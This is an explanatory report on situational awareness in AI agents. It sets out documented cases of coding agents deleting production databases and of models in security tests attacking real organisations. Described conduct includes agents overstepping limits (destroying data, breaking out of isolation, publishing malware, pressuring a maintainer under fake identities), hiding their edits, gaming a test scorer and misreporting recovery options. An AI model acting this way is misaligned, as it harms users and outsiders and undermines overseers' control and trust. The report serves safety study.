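# AI agents that mistake real systems for tests: too little situational awareness as a safety hazard

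## What an agent needs to know about where it is running

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools that can change files, systems or accounts. Its safety depends partly on whether it knows what its actions will affect. An agent that mistakes a real system for a disposable one may delete, overwrite or attack things that people depend on.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of a production system that developers use to try out changes before they go live. Production is the live system that real users and real data depend on. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent encountered a mismatched credential,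 looked for a way around it, found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that the backups were also deleted and that the outage lasted 30 hours. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying."

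A sandbox is an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Scope is the set of systems and actions that a task authorises. A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a security test in which the model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Because breaking in is the assigned task, the model may do things within the scope that would be crimes outside it.

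Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so context compaction replaces a long working history with a summary that lets the agent continue. After compaction, the agent retains only what the summary kept from its earlier work. If the summary omits a warning, the agent loses it, and if the summary records a guess as a fact, the guess will look like a fact from then on.

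### Situational awareness, evaluation awareness and simulation awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and what its actions can affect. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and fairly exact definition, in which a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, and can recognise which of these stages it is in. Its knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. The paper's example is an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but will not look for it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

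That definition is too narrow for agents because it concerns only the stages of a model's life. The PocketOS agent was in deployment, and knowing that it was not in testing would not have saved the database. It did not know which company system the volume belonged to, which is why the last part of the broader definition covers what an agent's actions can affect.

Two narrower kinds of awareness are easy to confuse. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, especially for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Simulation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that the systems or people it deals with are simulated. A model in a CTF may reasonably believe that its target is simulated, and know that a grader will check the flag, without suspecting that anyone is studying its behavior.

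*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, used 100 simulated security scenarios to measure separately how often models suspected a simulation and how often they suspected an alignment test. Most of the eight models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as the code-hosting site GitHub were simulated. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The two kinds of awareness can distort test results in opposite directions. A model that knows it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates its misconduct. The test understates misconduct if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it suspects an alignment test.

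Not all researchers distinguish an agent's belief that its environment is simulated from a belief that it is being evaluated. *Trilemma* (2026) does, calling an agent "simulation-aware" only if it takes its surroundings to be simulated and never suggests that someone invented the people, the records or the predicament for its benefit. Such agents have usually noticed that time moves forward only when they call a tool. By contrast, the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a remark about a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment" as evaluation awareness, and the one in *Propensity Inference* (2026) includes any suspicion that the environment is hypothetical or not genuine. These broad definitions may be good enough for deciding whether to trust a test result. They are poorly suited to studying agents that mistake real systems for tests, because a model that wrongly calls a live website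 simulated would score the same as one that correctly guesses it is being tested.

Most of the concern so far has been about models that know too much. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the usual worry, that a model which recognises a safety test could behave well to pass it and then behave differently once deployed, so that the test fails without anyone noticing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) credits the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 with the first tests that use a model's answers to measure what it knows about itself and its situation, such as whether it can tell an evaluation from real use. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, and listed this among the main developments since the previous edition.

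How much this recognition changes behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that extends to robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed evaluation awareness, compared with 39% of the others. But in one episode of the same study, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, that the right answer might be to refuse, and that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and then poured. In the earlier work briefly reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects also varied between models in size and even in direction.

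### Two possible errors

The usual worry concerns a model whose belief is correct. Beliefs about the environment can also be wrong, in either direction.

| What is true | What the agent concludes | What tends to follow | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is real | It is a test or a simulation | The agent takes risks it would otherwise avoid | Lost data, outages, harm to outsiders, often beyond repair |
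| The system is a test | It is real | The agent holds back, asks permission or refuses | Lost time and a score that understates its ability; the tester can run it again |

When an agent mistakes a test for a real situation, the mistake is mostly a nuisance. Evaluators who study alignment even welcome it, because it shows them how the agent behaves when it thinks the stakes are real.

An agent that mistakes a real system for a test can do permanent damage. In a sandbox, deletion does little harm because someone can rebuild the environment from a stored copy, but an agent that carries the same habits into production may delete the only copy. The effects of some actions also spread beyond the control of whoever took them. Retracting a message doesn't undo what a stranger has already done in response, and withdrawing harmful software doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed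 it. The damage is often the first unmistakable sign that the system was real, and in the PocketOS case nine seconds was too short for a person to step in.

Developers recognise this error, though they have studied it less. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, revised in September 2026, OpenAI warns that a model may behave carelessly in a test because it mistakenly believes it is only in a toy environment. There are traces of the same confusion in ordinary use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) looked for reasoning about grading, reward or oversight in real traffic. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations and in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. These rates are very low, and reasoning about a grader is not yet a harmful act, but none of the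 confirmed samples showed awareness that the model was in deployment.

### Real, which environment, authorised

Asking whether an agent knows where it is combines three separate questions: whether the system is real, which of several real environments it is, and whether the agent is authorised to act on it.

Whether an agent's situation is real is a separate question from which environment it is working in. A staging environment runs on real machines, may hold copies of real customers' records, and can send real e-mails if it is carelessly configured. An agent can also be right that it is working for a real company without knowing which of the company's databases it has open. Whether the agent is authorised to act is a third question, because plenty of legitimate work changes production, and a task can forbid using a simulated system.

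Suppose a city library asks an agent to delete duplicate reader accounts from the staging copy of its catalogue, and the agent finds two database addresses in the settings. It correctly concludes that the library and its readers are real, but it picks the wrong address and deletes real readers' accounts from production. Its mistake is about which environment it is working in. In a second version, the agent identifies both databases correctly, finds the same duplicates in production, and deletes those too because its password works there. It knows where it is, but it exceeds its authority, because the library asked for changes to staging only. In a third version, the agent wrongly decides that the library is fictional and the job is an exercise, but it harms nobody because it keeps to staging, as the request specified.

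An agent that respects its scope can be wrong about whether a system is real and do no damage, but knowing that a system is real doesn't prevent damage if the agent assumes it has permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. The model had assumed that the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target.

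A milder case comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which replayed past internal tasks with simulated tools. A user asked for some fake accounts in a staging workspace. When the model was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to write the accounts directly into the database without asking. The model was working in the right environment but wasn't authorized to change it that way.

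### Why the agent has only indirect evidence

A human engineer who is unsure about a server can call a colleague or check the label on the machine, but an agent has to infer where it is running from the text in its context, the outputs of its tools and what it learned in training. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes situational awareness as a capacity to infer hidden properties of the setting in which a model runs.

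An agent's context includes the user's request, file names, labels and, after compaction, the agent's own summary. Any of this text can be wrong about where the agent is running. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

Tool outputs are closer to the facts, but many of them fit more than one environment. An observation helps only to the extent that it is more probable in one environment than in another. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. Suppose an agent starts at even odds between staging and production and finds a table of 40,000 customers. If staging receives a full copy of that table every night, the agent would see much the same rows in either environment, so the ratio is about one and the odds stay about even. If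 the agent instead finds an order that a customer placed twenty seconds ago, and such an order is fifty times more likely to appear in production, the odds become fifty to one in favor of production.

Agents can notice small details that suggest a system is simulated. In early runs of the experiment in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after the crew of a simulated habitat worked out that it was a simulation. In their reports, they cited placeholder crew names and sensor timestamps that counted up from zero. After the experimenters corrected these and other defects, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes. The experimenters acknowledge that the corrections changed what agents wrote but cannot guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real. Such details also don't prove that a system is simulated,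 because developers leave placeholder names in live databases and many ordinary devices count time from the moment they start.

A model whose training contained many exercises and few live systems may start out expecting an exercise, and it then needs stronger evidence to conclude that it is working on a real system.

Sometimes the fact that determines whether a command is safe is in a place the agent has no particular reason to check. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the software company Wisp's account of its own accident, describes a coding agent that automatically picked up the production database's address from a settings file in its working folder, without ever looking for production credentials. The command that wiped the database would have done no damage if the file had contained a local address.

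People who investigate such failures have a similar difficulty, because they must infer what the agent believed. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. The words a model uses in its reasoning are also unreliable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a model that called the same scenario both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

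Examining a model's internal activations does not yet settle whether it thinks it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). At the best layer of each model, it separated evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of what each model wrote. Across individual prompts, the two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations always below 0.19. Part of this gap may arise because the classifier was detecting style, since benchmark questions are also written differently from everyday chat. But shifting a model's activations towards the "evaluation" side made it write more about being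 tested, so the classifier had found something that affects what the model writes. A chain of thought that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model has no view on whether it is in one. The PocketOS agent's confession also does not establish what the agent believed when it deleted the volume, because it was written afterwards in answer to a question.

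## Coding agents that deleted live systems by mistake

The PocketOS deletion is one of three well-documented cases in which a coding agent destroyed a live database that its user meant to keep. In the other two, the educator Alexey Grigorev lost a course platform in February 2026, and the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin lost a database on the coding service Replit in July 2025. The founders and some of the companies involved have published accounts, which don't always agree.

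### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion. The agent ran inside Cursor, a code editor, and was working in staging when it ran into the mismatched credential. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found a token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not know that the token could also delete volumes. A single request to Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume that held the production database. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so by Crane's account the backups were deleted too.

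The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect vehicles from car rental firms that use PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

Railway recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's reply for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote before the recovery, so press reports based on that first post, such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, still list three months of reservations as lost. The OECD's record gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, but in Crane's post that figure is how long Railway had been unable to say whether it could recover the data.

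Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", since customers could create tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make this choice obvious. Crane's complaint about operations still seems fair, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists would have restricted the agent to managing domains.

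They also describe the backups differently. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. At the time, customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's staff knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's data loss on 13 April 2026, an employee explained that the 48-hour window did not cover the API. Railway extended it to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

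None of this explains why an agent with a staging task deleted a production volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". Crane treats this answer as a confession, but the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted would be better evidence, and Crane's post does not include it.

The agent's goal is a better reason to suspect that it held a wrong belief. Wiping a staging database to start again with matching credentials is a crude but recognisable repair, while wiping the production database would have done nothing to fix staging.

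Railway's documentation could also lead to this mistake. *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes databases and volumes as separate for each environment, which suggests that deleting one in staging leaves production alone. But *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in a specific environment, and the delete command acts on the volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the agent got the volume's identifier. The agent may have picked production's volume by mistake, or deleted one that both environments shared.

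People run into the same uncertainty. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a Railway customer who wanted to remove a leftover staging database first asked whether this would also delete the production one. The PocketOS agent could have asked Crane the same question.

A wrong belief about the environment therefore probably played a part, but it could not have caused the loss alone. The agent had no authority to delete a volume even in staging, and a token with narrower permissions would have stopped it whatever it believed. The agent also quoted two rules against itself. One told it never to guess, and it admitted that it had guessed. The other told it not to run destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. That rule does not mention storage volumes, but its intent fairly clearly covers deleting them.

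### DataTalks.Club: a record of the wrong infrastructure

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning. He hosts its course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and manages it with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records the infrastructure it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform plans as though nothing exists yet. Its destroy command removes everything the file lists.

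Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that on 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the course platform's Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything from scratch. Grigorev stopped it when he saw an unexpectedly long list of new resources, but it had already created some of them.

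Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. When the agent got stuck deleting the duplicates individually, it proposed running Terraform's destroy command, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". But the state file now listed the live platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

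The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots along with it. AWS support then found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a set-up mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation about what was "real". This explanation merges two faults with opposite effects. While the state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, was missing, Terraform created unwanted duplicates, but a destroy command would have spared the live platform because it was not on the list. Once the old file was restored, the live platform was back on the list and a destroy command could delete it.

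Grigorev gave a second account in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that differs in places from his written post-mortem. In the post-mortem, he writes only that he did not stop the agent from running the destroy command. In the interview, he recalls thinking that the idea made sense, and Rootly's summary says he approved it. The interview adds that he had turned off the agent's permission prompts. He also recalls telling the agent that this was production, not to touch it, and to show him a list before deleting anything. Neither account mentions such a list before the final command.

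Of the three cases, this one most clearly involves a mistaken belief, but the belief was about which resources the command would reach, not about whether the platform was a test. Grigorev made the same mistake, and by his account the agent had been working under an explicit warning about production. The agent arguably had less excuse, since it had unpacked the archive itself, but neither account shows whether it connected the new state file with the command it then proposed. Permissions also mattered, because Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for approval, but the post-mortem's timeline records that the command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev blames himself in both accounts.

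### Replit: one database for development and production

Lemkin, the founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours in July 2025 building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had a file of standing instructions to change nothing without permission. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which draws on Lemkin's screenshots, the agent reported that the database appeared empty and ran a command that applies an app's planned structure to its database. SaaStr says the database lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

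Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible. It was possible because Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

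The agent's false statement about rollback is a good reason to distrust its explanation that it ran the command because it had "panicked". Nobody could check that explanation the way Lemkin could check the statement about rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

Accounts of the incident differ on some details. Lemkin has often said that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects the warnings to the freeze, but in the news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the remark follows a separate complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. SaaStr also refers to "live business data", while heise reports Lemkin's comment that the app was a demo, although the deleted data was real.

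There is little evidence that Replit's agent was wrong about its environment. It may have been wrong about the contents of the database, but the accounts do not establish why the database looked empty. The people involved were more clearly mistaken, since SaaStr admits that its team never imagined that preview and development shared one database. Because of this, an agent working in development was also working in production, and knowing that it was in development would not have protected the data. The main causes were that the agent had too much access and disregarded an instruction.

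### How work meant for staging reaches production

Developers often use the same names in every environment so that the same code can run in each. Since separating its development and production databases, Replit has used the name DATABASE_URL for the address of both, with a different value in each environment. An agent reading the code therefore cannot tell from the name which database it will reach.

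A database's label can also be wrong. During Replit's changeover, a user asked in the forum thread *Development Database?* why that heading had appeared above data that real customers were using. An agent that trusted the heading would have treated those customers' records as test data. Another user complained, in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, that the agent kept assuming there was still a single database after the split. It had been writing to the development database, and the data would not carry over to production. One user's complaint is thin evidence, but it shows the same confusion causing a harmless error.

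Credentials can also lead agents to delete live systems by mistake. A person who creates a powerful key for a narrow job usually remembers the job, but an agent that finds the key in a file may see only that it works. Railway's API had no way to distinguish the key's intended use from other uses. As Abdelwahab explains, it accepted the PocketOS request just as it would have accepted one from an automated deployment script.

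The information that determines a command's target may also be missing or out of date, as Grigorev's state file was. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a similar failure in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The settings file pointed at production, and the tool had no check for this. Prisma adds that when a warning blocks an automated command, the error message often includes the option that overrides it. An agent trying to finish its task can then use that option to bypass the warning.

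All these routes involve the assumption that an action affects only the environment the task is about. A request may mention only staging, but the address, credential and state file a command uses determine which systems it affects. If all three are valid for production, the command succeeds without an error, and the agent gets no sign that it is acting on production.

People make the same assumption about backups. Grigorev learned only after the deletion that AWS removes a database's automatic backups together with the database. Crane faults Railway for mentioning a similar rule only deep in its documentation. In both cases, the command that deleted the data could also delete the backups meant to protect against mistakes.

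Abdelwahab argues that agents often fail to distinguish staging from production, or misunderstand the difference. But this is the impression of Railway, a hosting company defending its own product, and the company has not published any measurements to support it.

### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often agents damage live systems in this way. These three cases are public because founders with an audience chose to write about them. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS in its record for the Railway API and Replit in its record for SaaStr. It compiled those entries from press reports, so its totals partly depend on what journalists find interesting, and an agent's written confession interests them more than data quietly restored from a backup.

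The bias could run in either direction. Companies have good reasons to keep such losses private, and a small team that restores its data in an hour may never mention the loss. But an agent that notices it has the wrong database and stops leaves nothing to report. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks agents carry out with access to production, which none of these accounts or records provides.

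## Cyber tests in which models attacked real organisations

In 2026, several agents attacked organisations that had nothing to do with their task. All of them were taking security tests and could reach the internet. The coding agents that deleted live databases, by contrast, were working for the people whose data they destroyed.

Most of these incidents became known within two weeks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found attacks it had missed. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed a separate incident in progress.

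The incidents look alike from the outside, but the models had different ideas of what they were attacking.

| Model and tester | Internet access | What the model took its target to be | What the target was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Open by mistake | Machines belonging to the exercise | A third party's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Open by mistake | A real company taking part in the exercise | An unrelated company with a similar name |
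| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Open by mistake | A simulated software registry | PyPI, the public registry for Python software |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Open by mistake | Other competitors' practice targets in a replica of the internet | Unrelated organisations' systems |
| An OpenAI model (Irregular) | Open by mistake | Part of the simulated environment | A real website |
| Claude Mythos 5 (AISI) | Open on purpose | A simulated persona | The human maintainer of a public software project |
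| Two OpenAI models (OpenAI) | Blocked, but the agents broke through | An outside company that was not part of the task | Hugging Face |

### Anthropic's four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

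No prompt listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag, so a model that came across an unfamiliar system had no list to check it against. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, which is standard when testers want to measure what a model can do. In each run, one copy of the model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

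The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command for giving up did not work because the test software was misconfigured. It tried to abort seven more times.

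Unable to stop, the model looked for other ways to reach its target and eventually found a machine that belonged to a third party. It treated the machine as part of the exercise, although it never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. At one point it considered that it might be dealing with unrelated machines, but carried on until it reached its limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. If the command had worked the first time, the run would have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine.

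Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the web application of a real company with a nearly identical name. The model knew that this company was real and assumed it was in scope.

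The model counted 433 users in the application. It downloaded their e-mail addresses, read private data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the incidents it had found by then.

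During the attack, the model found accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. An agent that already assumed the company was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise could easily read such an account as confirmation, so earlier intrusions may have made a real system look more like a test.

Claude Mythos 5 began in a simulated environment, but within about 30 actions it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the registry from which programmers install most Python software, and expected the fictional company's computers to install it. It believed PyPI was a simulated copy. Early on it had considered that the registry might be real, which would make publishing the package a real attack, but it talked itself out of the idea.

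The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an e-mail address to register, so it tried many providers, searched for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. It published the package after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it, less than an hour after publication.

Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. But one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

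The damage was limited mainly because the package happened to be installed by security firms. The model had not chosen these firms and did not know they existed, and the package would have run on any other computer that installed it during that hour. Anthropic later judged the Mythos 5 run the most worrying of the four because of how the model behaved, although Opus 4.7 had taken more data.

The fourth model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target machine until the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

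The model then scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It decided that the machines near its original target were practice targets for other competitors and tried to enter several of them. It got into one, downloaded files and installed a script to control it remotely. Much later in the run it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Anthropic first described this as an encouraging sign, but its later experiments suggest that the model might easily have continued.

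The models made two kinds of mistake. Mythos 5 and the internal model thought the internet was simulated. The two Opus models were wrong about where the exercise ended, a mistake that did not depend on that belief. All the models except Mythos 5 had a similar reason to look for other targets, because the intended one had become unreachable or had resisted them for a long time. Mythos 5 chose the public registry early, after reading a document in the exercise that seemed to offer a way in. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended that route, but thinks it plausible. If they did, Mythos 5 may have read the puzzle correctly but been wrong about which registry it was using.

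### An OpenAI model and a name shared with a real website

Irregular found another such case in its tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) writes that the models were supposed to find hidden information in a simulated environment and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had again left the connection open. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and one model broke into the real website because it mistook it for part of the simulation. It found credentials there and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but had not finished its audit.

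The OpenAI incident closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. In both, a test designer invented a company with almost the same name as a real organisation, and an open connection let the model find the real one. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but OpenAI's model reportedly did not.

OpenAI adds that Irregular has told it about related incidents involving other labs' models in the same testing environment. Five of the incidents described here happened in exercises from one supplier, so they are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than five failures in unrelated tests would be. But they show that models from two developers made similar mistakes in similar conditions.

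### The UK AI Security Institute and the simulated maintainer

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks, and wanted the agents to have the resources of a capable human attacker, including the ability to download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

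In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub that had no connection with the test. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. It also sent messages and files meant to persuade people, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

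The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated analysis environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the attack for AISI, report that Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and wrongly stated that they were simulated and part of the evaluation. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so a false statement that it was offline cannot explain this mistake. The prompt also contained more guidance than Anthropic's had. According to OpenAI's account of the same tests, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

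AISI's first report was more cautious about the agent's beliefs. It described the evidence as mixed and drew no conclusion about whether or when the agent had understood that it was acting on the real world. The agent's efforts at concealment could mean that it knew it was deceiving a real person, but an agent that thought it was facing simulated defenders would also have reason to hide its actions from them.

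Task difficulty was another factor. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were more modest. In one, it reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, tried to work around account restrictions and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code intended for the practice network, but the setup did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server. OpenAI explains both actions as attempts to find a way into the range. The model could have made such attempts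 without believing the outside services were simulated, so these actions are weak evidence that it mistook real systems for simulated ones.

AISI discovered the incident when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. By then the most active agent had been dealing with real people for some time, and other agents had found and reused accounts and files it had left on GitHub.

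### Hugging Face: agents that knew the target was out of scope

The Hugging Face attack was the largest incident of the summer, but the agents did not mistake real systems for a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack software through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began to get around these restrictions on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

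OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to examine the agents' reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared software service, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

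Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not give them the flag. They looked for ways to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI's report emphasises that agents inferred Hugging Face might host solutions or other material related to their tasks. METR puts more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer's code or how it worked, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model made these classifications and the investigators did not inspect them in detail, so it is uncertain which motive was more common. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them with the test, not because they thought it was their assigned target.

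The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised this but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

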